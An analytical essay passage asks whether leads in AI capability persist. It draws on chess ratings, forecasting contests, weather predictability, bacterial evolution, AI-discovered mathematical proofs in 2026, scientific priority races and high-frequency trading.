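If *p* is 70%, the best score a forecaster can expect is 0.21, by saying 70%. One who says 60% can expect 0.22, and one who says 65% can expect 0.2125. Halving the error in judgement removes three quarters of the gap in scores, so forecasters can get almost equal scores while their judgements still differ. The limit also depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone with better information might be able to tell that the probability this time is 95%, and could then expect a score below 0.05.

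The remaining reason is that each improvement may take more money, time or computing power than the last, as often happens in research. A rival with the resources to make the next improvement still gets ahead, so this isn't an upper limit on performance.

### Do chess ratings show diminishing returns?

In January 2018, Felten argued on the Princeton CITP blog that machine design may get harder to improve as it advances. The best chess programs' Elo ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power grew by about 60% a year and chess algorithms also improved exponentially. If designing machines works the same way, an AI that becomes exponentially more intelligent will get better at designing its successor only at a steady pace.

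Felten models this by letting intelligence grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Intelligence then increases roughly as *T* log *T*, where *T* is time, which is barely faster than a straight line. In this model, intelligence never stops growing, but it doesn't explode. A system that has been improving for 1,000 years would be about 15 times as intelligent as one improving for 100.

The straight line in chess also depends on the choice of scale. Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. Ratings rose by about 50 points a year, which multiplied a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.33 each year and by more than 5,000 over 30 years. The odds therefore grew exponentially, as computing power did, but more slowly.

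Felten answered this objection in a follow-up, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). Any measure that grows linearly can be converted into one that grows exponentially, and vice versa, so we have to ask which scale is natural. Felten prefers Elo because chess officials chose it and the US Chess Federation spaces its classes of player evenly, 200 points apart. A reader replied that chess results only rank players, so any numbers assigned to them are arbitrary. Felten agreed that this was arguably true of chess, but said other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition.

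When two rivals compete directly, they care about their odds of winning, and on that scale steady Elo gains are large. But according to the essay on measuring AI, odds don't carry over to tasks without an opponent. A program that beats another at coding contests by 1,000 to 1 isn't 1,000 times better at coding. Designing a machine is mostly a task without an opponent, so we can't use the chess graph to infer how quickly returns diminish in machine design.

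The follow-up also estimates how close chess programs were to the ceiling on ratings. Felten estimates that a player who makes a mistake on 1% of moves would get through about half of all games without one, if each side makes 50 moves a game, and would score evenly with a perfect opponent in those games. The player would therefore earn at least 25% of the points overall, so the perfect opponent would be at most about 200 Elo points stronger. Research by Ken Regan put perfect play at a rating of around 3600, and Felten expected ratings to level off within a few years.

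Stockfish has since been rated 3700, and its developers are still improving it. Ratings from different lists aren't strictly comparable, but the earlier estimate of the ceiling was probably too low. If experts can misjudge the ceiling in chess, where one certainly exists, a claim that a less well understood activity is close to its limit needs strong evidence.

### Does unpredictability limit strategy?

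Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue from uncertainty instead of cost. They expect a company with an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over one whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers. Markets and countries contain many people whose behaviour is hard to predict, and small surprises grow over time. Beyond some point, the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb, so extra ability doesn't help. AI should therefore help most with work that people can judge as soon as it is finished, such as a bridge design or software.

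They also argue that long plans are hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, 37% of 100-step attempts succeed, but only about one in 23,000 attempts of 1,000 steps. This difficulty doesn't set an upper limit on performance, because a more reliable system can learn longer plans. If the chance of a dead end falls to 0.1% per step, 37% of 1,000-step attempts succeed.

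Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance exams. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the very top of the range.

This evidence is weak because boards and voters also choose leaders for their contacts, ambition and charm, and because differences among ordinary people can't show what an ability far outside the human range would achieve. In the same data, chief executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest. That could mean ability matters more when decisions are bigger, though large companies may also attract more able candidates.

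One of the essay's readers objected that an AI needs only one long strategy that humans can't match, while the essay's argument has to rule out every such strategy. Another reader pointed out that science depends on long-range plans. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

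A more serious difficulty is that a competitor can win a long contest without a long plan. Suppose two companies start out equal and both forecast only a month ahead, but one does it slightly better and so grows 1% more each month. It can make a new plan every month, each time from a stronger position. After ten years it will be 3.3 times as large as its rival, even though neither could have predicted the market that far ahead. When gains carry over from one month to the next, a limit on how far ahead competitors can predict doesn't put the same limit on how large a lead can grow.

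Greater ability might even help more in long projects. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the example of a programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary and who takes twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long. In a large organisation, such differences multiply over many levels. The essay also considers the opposite possibility, that the number of options in complex work grows so fast that humans are already close to the best achievable level, and leaves the question open.

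### Is the limit at the human level?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think computers outplay people at chess mainly because they are faster, and that in many other activities most of the remaining error comes from chance. They expect trained humans, especially in teams with simple automated tools, to be close to the limit in forecasting political events and in persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better at either.

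AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that some error is irreducible but argues that there is no reason for the limit to be at the human level. Forecasting has improved several times within living memory. Philip Tetlock's research, which began in the 1980s, identified "superforecasters", people who predict events unusually well. The forecasting platform Metaculus later found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. At each stage, someone could have mistaken the best existing method for the limit.

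*AI is Not Normal Technology* adds the example of predicting protein shapes, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% until DeepMind's program AlphaFold reached about 90%. This shows that a long plateau need not be a limit. It is weaker evidence about elections, because a protein's shape depends mostly on its chemical sequence, which scientists already had, while an election can depend on events that haven't happened yet.

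### What do forecasting contests show?

Metaculus has been running contests between AI forecasting programs, or bots, and a team of ten professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 contest, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Metaculus also gave 99 of these questions to the professionals and hid the professionals' answers from the bots. The bot team was made up of the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals didn't answer. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

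*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the professionals' average lead, in points per question, for every season so far.

| Season | Professionals' lead | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

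On a yes-or-no question, a team's score against another is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the other team gave. A lead of 20 points is like giving the correct answer 61% when the other team gives it 50%, and a lead of 0.26 points is like giving it 50.1%.

The two teams now appear level, possibly for one of two reasons. The professionals may have been at the limit all along, and the bots may now have reached it too. Or the bots may be improving steadily and happen to be passing the professionals this year. We can't tell which from the scores alone, because they compare the teams only with each other.

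If the limit is shared, the gap should stay near zero in future seasons however much the models improve, but if the bots are overtaking, they should soon have a clear lead. A contest of the present size could detect a large lead but not a small one. In spring, the 95% confidence interval extended 3.6 points on either side of the result. Metaculus would need about 1,300 questions, instead of 99, to narrow that to one point.

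Averaging the teams' forecasts would be another test. Two teams at the same limit, working from the same information, would give nearly the same probabilities, so the average would be no more accurate than either forecast. If the average beat both forecasts, each team must have known something that the other missed, and neither would have been at the limit.

The detailed results hint at room for improvement. In spring, the bots did better than the professionals on questions with numerical answers and worse on the others, although Metaculus warns that these samples are small. The best single bot trailed the professionals by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by only about two, so the best single bot had not reached the limit on performance. In the individual rankings, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

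de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, also sees room for improvement. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, notes that bots still fail to read some web pages, make mistakes with probability and are sometimes overconfident. Some of these faults should be easy to fix, which suggests that the bots are not close to their ceiling.

Open contests also suggest that AI is overtaking human forecasters, though their results are noisier. In the spring Metaculus Cup, humans took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls this a statistical dead heat, since any contest of about 50 questions involves a lot of luck. AFP reported in October that AI systems took the first two places in the summer edition.

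### Equal skill or the same information?

A second set of results comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

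The human forecasts were from 2024, however, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for questions the humans never answered. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating of their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and has planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

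For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent price, which is the crowd's estimate of the probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the accuracy of 527 sets of forecasts with that of the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters appeared to beat it when tested alone.

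The price accounts for much of what ordinary models achieve on these questions. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters also had the price. Forecasters who start from the same good estimate will get similar scores even if their abilities differ a lot, much as correspondence chess players do when they use the same engines.

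Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market at forecasting the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they gave a cut a 100% chance, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. An AI system that the Financial Times tested on the same kind of decision only matched the market, and it relied heavily on market prices. If the superforecasters' record holds up, the AI had reached the limit of what those prices contained, but better judgement could still improve on the market's forecast.

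So far, the Metaculus comparison between teams is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, but the humans' lead shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year. If the bots clearly beat a professional team, that would show that the humans had not been at the limit.

### How far ahead can anyone predict the weather?

Weather forecasting is the standard example of a limit that comes from chaos. In 1966, researchers reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Meteorologists extrapolated from this that forecasts of a particular day's weather could be useful only up to about two weeks ahead.

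If forecast errors always took five days to double, forecasters would gain another five days each time they halved the error in their measurements. Each halving would be harder than the last, but there would be no ceiling. Edward Lorenz, who made the butterfly effect famous, argued in 1969 that errors in smaller features of the weather grow faster. If the first halving gained five days and each later one gained half as much as the one before, even endless improvement in the measurements would never gain more than ten days in total, which would be a true ceiling.

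*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges the two-week limit on weather forecasting. The researchers used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions of past forecasts, and got useful predictions for at least 33 days. But they chose adjustments that reduced the error against the weather that followed, which a forecaster can't know in advance. The result suggests that the limit may be much further away with nearly perfect starting data, but it doesn't show that anyone can reach it today.

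The adjustments may have corrected for faults in the weather model as well as in the data. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) examines the related question of whether accurate AI weather models miss the butterfly effect. In a model without it, small errors would grow too slowly, which could make the weather seem more predictable than it is.

If better starting data extend the limit, two equally skilled forecasters can have different limits. A country with more satellites and weather stations could forecast the weather further ahead than a rival with the same AI, and the rival could not catch up just by improving its software.

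### Bacteria that are still improving

Some of the best evidence of long improvement without a visible ceiling comes from biology. In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a little sugar, and the bacteria go through six or seven generations before the sugar runs out. The researchers also freeze samples at regular intervals, so they can later revive an ancestor and measure fitness directly by having it compete with its descendants.

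Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. In both, *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor, *t* is the number of generations, and *a* and *b* are constants estimated separately for each curve:

levelling off: *w* = 1 + *at*/(*t* + *b*)

power law: *w* = (1 + *bt*)^*a*

The first curve approaches a maximum of 1 + *a*, while the power law slows down but has no upper bound. The power law fitted the data better. When the researchers fitted the curves to only the earlier generations, the power law also predicted later fitness well, whereas the first curve underestimated it. By the end, the bacteria were growing about 70% faster than their ancestor in direct competition.

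The experiment shows that improvement can continue for 50,000 generations even in a simple, unchanging environment. It doesn't prove that fitness can rise forever. A cell needs some minimum time to copy itself, and over that many generations a curve with a very distant ceiling would look much the same as one with no ceiling.

When progress slows without stopping, a lead in ability shrinks but can still decide a contest. A power law with *b* = 0.005 and *a* = 0.1 comes close to the measured fitness at 50,000 generations. Under this power law, a population 5,000 generations ahead of another has a 7% fitness advantage when it reaches generation 10,000, but only about 1% at generation 50,000. If the two then shared a flask, even that 1% advantage would turn equal numbers into more than 100 to 1 within about 700 generations, or three and a half months, because the advantage compounds each generation.

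The twelve populations had been improving at similar rates. After about 31,500 generations, one of them pulled ahead by evolving the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the liquid from the start but which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. That population then grew several-fold.

### What makes a system open-ended?

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended to an observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. Novel means that, however much the observer has seen, later products will eventually be harder to predict from that experience. Learnable means that seeing more of the earlier products makes the later ones easier to predict. A television showing random static is not open-ended because watching it for longer doesn't help anyone predict the next picture.

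The definition depends on the observer, and a system can meet it and still have a ceiling. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept producing moves that experts found surprising and could learn from, even though Go has fixed rules and a best possible result. An observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in those moves. The fact that an activity keeps producing things that are new to people is therefore not evidence that it has no upper limit.

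## Do leads last in science and mathematics?

Two chess players can play again from the same starting position, but a theorem only needs proving once, so whoever comes second can't win the next round by proving it again. Once the winner publishes the proof, everyone can use it, including rivals. The answer also tends to raise new questions, and the competition moves on to problems that nobody could have worked on before.

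Whether a science runs out of discoveries therefore doesn't determine whether one competitor stays ahead. The leader might change every month in a science that never runs out, and a single laboratory might make all the remaining discoveries in one that is nearly exhausted.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it takes to keep progress going. They start from an identity:

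growth rate = research productivity × research effort

They measure effort by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, which approximates the number of researchers. If effort rises and growth doesn't, research productivity must have fallen.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort behind this rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level, or by almost 7% a year. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that research productivity in the US economy as a whole halves every 13 years.

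Chips kept improving at the same pace throughout as companies spent more, so these figures show that improvements became more expensive, not that they reached a limit. Rising costs don't necessarily help followers. A follower that can't copy the last improvement has to pay to develop it too, and one that can't afford the next improvement drops out. About two dozen companies made the most advanced chips around 2000, and only a handful do now.

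Critics object that the result depends on the scale, as it did with Felten's chess ratings. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages. If a team raises a crop's yield from one tonne to two, then from two to three, the gain falls from 100% to 50%, although the team added a tonne each time. Chip companies' research budgets also pay for other improvements, such as lower power use, and rival companies duplicate some of each other's work.

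It may also be that research on each product gets harder while new products keep offering easier gains, as the transistor did when it replaced the vacuum tube. The economy-wide figure should include such gains and still falls, but it depends on productivity statistics that measure new kinds of goods poorly.

### What AI solved in 2026

Mathematics allows a more direct search for a limit, because many famous problems had gone unsolved for decades. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic solved several of them within three months. The table also includes a cryptography discovery that both companies are keeping secret.

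| Result | Found by | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem: the equations of fluid flow can break down | OpenAI | Announced 8 September |
| Unique Games Conjecture: for many optimisation problems, even a slightly better approximation is out of reach of fast methods | OpenAI | Released 6 October |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false: a large family of logic puzzles is easier than experts assumed | OpenAI and Anthropic | Both found it on 16 October and announced it on 26 October |
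| Local smoothing conjecture: a limit on how sharply waves can focus | OpenAI | Announced 26 October |
| Riemann hypothesis: how the prime numbers are distributed | Anthropic | November |
| VP ≠ VNP: an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Both released it on 23 November |
| No method of multiplying large matrices can beat a certain speed | OpenAI | 24 November |
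| Weaknesses in widely used cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI | Announced 5 December, discovery dates secret |

Experts had not expected such fast progress. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls thinking in January that a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was 10 to 20 years away. In August, Anthropic's AI, Claude, had only a partial result related to the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic acknowledged drew heavily on published human work. Claude proved the full hypothesis three months later.

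So there was a lot of room to improve on what people had achieved, but we can't tell from these successes how much is left. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow counts 372 solved problems in OpenAI's release of 6 October. He adds in *Open No More* (2026) that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it attempted more than 3,700. The rest may be beyond any solver, or the next model may solve half of them.

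P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It is still open. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Gasarch's experience suggests caution about such forecasts.

One of the October results shows how a method can reach its limit while the field can still advance. Mathematicians want to know the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. For almost 70 years they knew only that the answer was four, five, six or seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four with a network of 1,581 points, and the obvious next step was to search for a larger network that would rule out five.

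In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, Gasarch (2026) at first assumed that OpenAI's AI had done this. The AI instead proved that any five-colouring could be turned into a more orderly kind, and that no colouring of that kind exists, so the answer must be six or seven.

In matrix multiplication, the AI did find a limit. Multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers by the school method takes about *n*³ steps. Volker Strassen reduced this to about *n*^2.81 in the late 1960s, and OpenAI's AI reached *n*^2.25 in October 2026. Seven weeks later it proved that no method can have a lower exponent. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that the proof of a limit shocked him more than its value, because he had expected such a proof to be almost as hard as P versus NP. Rivals can now match OpenAI's exponent but not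 beat it, though they could still find a method with the same exponent that runs faster on tables of practical size.

None of this refutes Bloom and colleagues, because AI may have produced these discoveries by making research effort far more plentiful, while each discovery still takes more effort than the last. The run that solved the Navier–Stokes problem used 10,000 AI agents and took 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). If all the agents worked throughout, that is about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. The economic value of the discoveries is unclear. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for the results of 6 October, though he expects the ideas behind them to lead to some.

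### What second place is worth

Scientists compete for priority, the credit for making a discovery first. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that they give their results away because they have to publish to claim this credit. He also argued that if one scientist had not made a discovery, in most cases another would have before long. With Elinor Barber, he studied 264 cases in which people had made the same discovery independently. There were two discoverers in 179 cases, three in 51 cases, and nine in two cases.

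If several scientists are usually close to the same discovery, a lead in time will usually be short. But Merton did not conclude that scientists are equally able. The physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 simultaneous discoveries, which he shared with some 30 other scientists. Each of them matched him on one or two problems, but hardly any could have matched him on all 32.

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein estimated how much a team loses by finishing second. Biologists deposit protein structures in an archive before publishing them, and the archive keeps each structure confidential for a time. This let Hill and Stein find teams that had finished the same structure without knowing about each other. The teams that lost the race were 2.5% less likely to publish and 18% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. They also received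 about 20% fewer citations, which left them with about 44% of the two teams' combined total. Biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein had expected a much larger penalty.

In Tullock's formula, this is a contest in which a small advantage wins only a slightly larger share of the prize. That makes it easier for the loser to stay in the field and win the next race. Unlike the loser of a patent race, though, these biologists still had a finished structure of their own to publish.

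### Two companies with the same theorem

OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly been in Merton's situation. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a puzzle with *n* on–off switches and a long list of conditions, each involving three of the switches. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions. Trying every setting takes 2^*n* attempts. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, was that no method could avoid this kind of exponential growth.

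Both companies' models found a faster method on 16 October, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), and both papers gave the same formula for its running time. This match suggests that the models' ideas were at least partly related.

The second tie concerns the determinant and the permanent of a table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger tables, the two still differ only in the signs of their terms. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. For the permanent, this conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, means that the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of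 *n*, the number of rows.

Anthropic released a proof first, and OpenAI followed a few hours later, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), puts the gap at 3 hours and 47 minutes. OpenAI is very unlikely to have started after seeing Anthropic's paper, because its own paper came with about 440,000 lines of computer-checked proof.

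The two theorems are not quite equal. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the minimum number of steps that each establishes for the permanent. Here *c* stands for a positive constant, which can differ between the two:

Anthropic: 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3))

OpenAI: 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(5/4))

Any fixed power of *n* can be written as 2^(*k* log *n*), so both formulas eventually exceed it. Anthropic's grows faster, so its theorem is stronger. The best known method takes about 2^*n* steps, far more than either minimum, so a third competitor could still improve on both. Aaronson's first impression was that the two proofs used similar techniques, with a compression step followed by one of the oldest arguments in the field.

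Much less is public about the tie in cryptography. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies say that "in recent months" their researchers separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They don't say whether they found the same weaknesses, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates. Outsiders therefore can't tell who was first or by how much, or whether one company's attack is stronger than the other's.

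### Does a tie mean equal ability?

People with the same tools can tie even if their own abilities differ, as in correspondence chess. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes two papers on a quantum cryptography problem that appeared three hours apart in July 2026. One was by Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student, and the other by the professors Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the same open question at an institute in Berkeley earlier that month, and Ragavan and the professors each gave it to the same OpenAI model. Ragavan checked on the model every two hours and redirected it when necessary, while the professors ran it inside a system designed to propose and criticise solutions. Ragavan had tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier, so the new model was probably the main reason for both the solution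 and the tie.

OpenAI and Anthropic use different models, but those models learn from much the same published mathematics, and both companies want to solve the same famous problems. Their release dates are also linked, because a company that has finished a proof has good reason to post it as soon as a rival posts one, before people start to doubt that it found the proof independently. The companies could therefore have found their proofs of VP ≠ VNP weeks apart and still published them within hours of each other.

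Even a genuine tie in discovery is weak evidence about ability. Suppose two laboratories start on a problem together, each with a constant daily chance of solving it, and each takes 180 days on average. They will finish within 24 hours of each other about 0.6% of the time. If one laboratory is twice as fast and averages 90 days, the chance of a tie is slightly higher, at 0.7%, because the race ends sooner. Over 100 such problems, the chance of at least one tie is 43% for the equal laboratories and 52% for the unequal ones.

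How often each laboratory comes first is much better evidence. Equal laboratories would each win about half the races, while one twice as fast as the other would win two thirds. The 2026 record is hard to interpret this way because the companies haven't published a full list of the problems they tried. Anthropic may never have attempted the Unique Games Conjecture, for example. The record does show that neither company was far enough ahead to be first at everything. OpenAI solved hundreds of problems in October, but Anthropic still proved the most famous one in November.

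Priority can be hard to establish even when the dates are known. Scientific American (2026) reported that two mathematicians also had a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the company had used their prompts or proofs. AI makes such disputes harder to settle because the source of a model's idea is difficult to trace.

### What secrecy changes

Publication lets followers catch up on a result quickly. People had failed to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 27 years. Within two days of the companies announcing their refutations, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler ones, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A month later, Cook (2026) reported another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

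But a reader who understands a proof still can't produce the next one as fast as whoever found the first. A company can publish every theorem its model proves and keep its lead in ability, as long as it doesn't release the model or explain how it trained it. Once the model is on sale, other researchers can use it too. Ananth told Hall that when someone mentions an open problem, people now first check whether GPT can solve it.

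If a company keeps the result secret too, the catch-up rate falls. In the earlier model of a lead, the gap settles at *g*/*c*, so halving the catch-up rate *c* doubles the gap. Secrecy can't reduce that rate to zero, however, because rivals may find the same thing for themselves, and the more near-peers there are, the shorter the head start. If a rival would take 180 days on average to find a weakness, again with a constant chance each day, the discoverer's average head start is 180 days over a single rival. With four such rivals searching independently, the first of them succeeds after an average of 45 days.

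Publicity can shorten the head start even if the method stays secret. Before December, a rival couldn't be sure that searching for flaws in current cryptography was worth the computing power, but it now knows that two companies have found some. According to the joint statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, and both companies have brought forward their own switch to newer cryptography to the first half of 2027. The lead may also expire without anyone catching up, because an attack loses value as its targets stop using the vulnerable systems, though it would still work on old messages that an attacker has already stored.

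Companies don't keep all such findings secret. Anthropic published an attack that its model Mythos found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. To restore the original level of security, HAWK's designers would have to double the size of its keys, which would remove much of its appeal. Publishing this attack helped people decide whether to adopt the scheme, whereas publishing a way to break a system that millions already use could help criminals before anyone had time to replace it.

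### When thinking isn't the slow part

Mathematicians can test an idea by checking the proof, but most scientists need experiments, which take time however able the researcher is. Suppose a project takes a year, with six months of thinking and six months of waiting for cells to grow. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast finishes in 6.6 months, and one who thinks a hundred times as fast finishes in 6.06, only about 16 days sooner. If the first researcher has equipment that halves the waiting time, they finish in 3.6 months, well before the second.

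This supports the argument from chess in one respect, because rivals with very different abilities can get nearly equal results. But it also shifts the lead to whoever owns the equipment. Rivals may need years to build a new laboratory, much longer than the afternoon it takes to read a paper.

A more able researcher can sometimes avoid the wait by choosing better experiments or replacing them with calculations. AlphaFold, for instance, has saved biologists a lot of laboratory work. But DeepMind trained it on protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, using the public archive that Hill and Stein used to study priority races. Other groups had access to the same data, so they could train similar programs. If one company had owned the archive, a rival with equally good programmers would have had to measure the proteins again.

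## What happened to leads in automated trading?

A trading program that comes second often earns nothing, unlike a laboratory that comes second in a scientific race, which can usually still publish its work. Computers took over most trading on the large exchanges during the 1990s and 2000s, so finance has the longest record of capable automated agents competing for money. Some firms try to react to public news sooner than their rivals, while others try to predict prices better. A lead in speed has held its value much better than a prediction method that rivals can read about.

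Arbitrage means buying something in one place and selling it, or something almost identical, in another at a higher price. Latency is the delay between an event and a trader's response reaching the exchange. An exchange lists the offers to buy and sell each stock in an order book. If the highest offer to buy is at $100.00 and the lowest offer to sell is at $100.02, anyone who wants to trade immediately has to sell at $100.00 or buy at $100.02. Firms called market makers keep offers on both sides and hope to earn the two-cent difference.

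### A race for an outdated price

Traders in Chicago buy and sell futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Shares in a fund that holds the same companies' stock trade on exchanges near New York, and the two prices should move together. An invented example shows what happens when the Chicago price moves first.

1. The futures price jumps. Shares in the fund are now worth $100.10, but a market maker is still offering 1,000 of them at $100.02.
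2. The news reaches several firms' computers by microwave link, within a few millionths of a second of one another.
3. The market maker's computer sends a message cancelling the offer. The other firms' computers send orders to buy at $100.02.
4. The exchange puts the messages in a queue and processes them one at a time.
5. If a buy order is first in the queue, its sender gets all 1,000 shares for $80 less than they are worth. The other buyers get nothing, and the cancellation is too late. If the cancellation is first, no buyer gets anything.

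Traders call this sniping, or latency arbitrage. No one in the example has private information or needs to forecast anything. Being as fast as everyone else doesn't protect the market maker. If six equally fast firms take part, including the market maker, one of the other five wins five races out of six. By contrast, a chess player can usually hold a draw against an equally strong opponent.

### Faster rivals, same prize

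In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) tracked this pair of prices from 2005 to 2011. The median arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and only 7 in 2011. The typical profit on each contract stayed about the same, apart from a rise during the financial crisis. Competition made traders faster but did not make the opportunities smaller or rarer. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

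Speed has a ceiling, because no signal can travel faster than light. Light needs about 8 milliseconds to go from Chicago to the data centres near New York and back. In 2010 a company called Spread Networks opened a nearly straight cable along this route, at an estimated cost of $300 million. The cable cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon brought it below 9, since signals travel faster through air than through glass fibre.

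The first two steps of the argument from chess hold here: there is a ceiling, and rivals have come close to it. But each race still has a winner, because the exchange has no equivalent of a draw. Budish and colleagues blame this on exchanges accepting orders at any instant and processing them one by one, which always puts somebody first, even if identical firms respond to the same news with the same equipment. Each firm therefore has a reason to keep paying to be slightly faster.

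Better technology can even make a small lead more decisive by making delays less variable. Suppose two firms' messages each pick up a random delay that follows a bell curve, and one firm is 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) faster on average. If the delays have a standard deviation of 1,000 microseconds, the faster firm wins 50.3% of the races. If the standard deviation falls to 5 microseconds, it wins 92%.

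### Who wins the races?

An ordinary record of the order book lists only the orders that succeeded, so researchers can't see who lost a race. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) instead uses the London Stock Exchange's complete message records for 43 trading days in August to October 2015. These 2.2 billion messages include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel.

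"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" counts a race when at least two participants tried to trade the same share at the same price, some succeeded and others failed, and their messages arrived too close together for the second sender to be reacting to the first. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, there would have been fewer than four a day. The first successful message most often beat the first failed one by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that arrived first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

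The races in an average FTSE 100 share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, yet they accounted for 22% of trading by value. An average race was worth about £2, and roughly one in five had lost the winner money a second later. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that all the races in British shares were worth about £60 million a year. Extrapolating to stock markets worldwide gives about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. The global figure is rough because it is based on nine weeks of data from one exchange.

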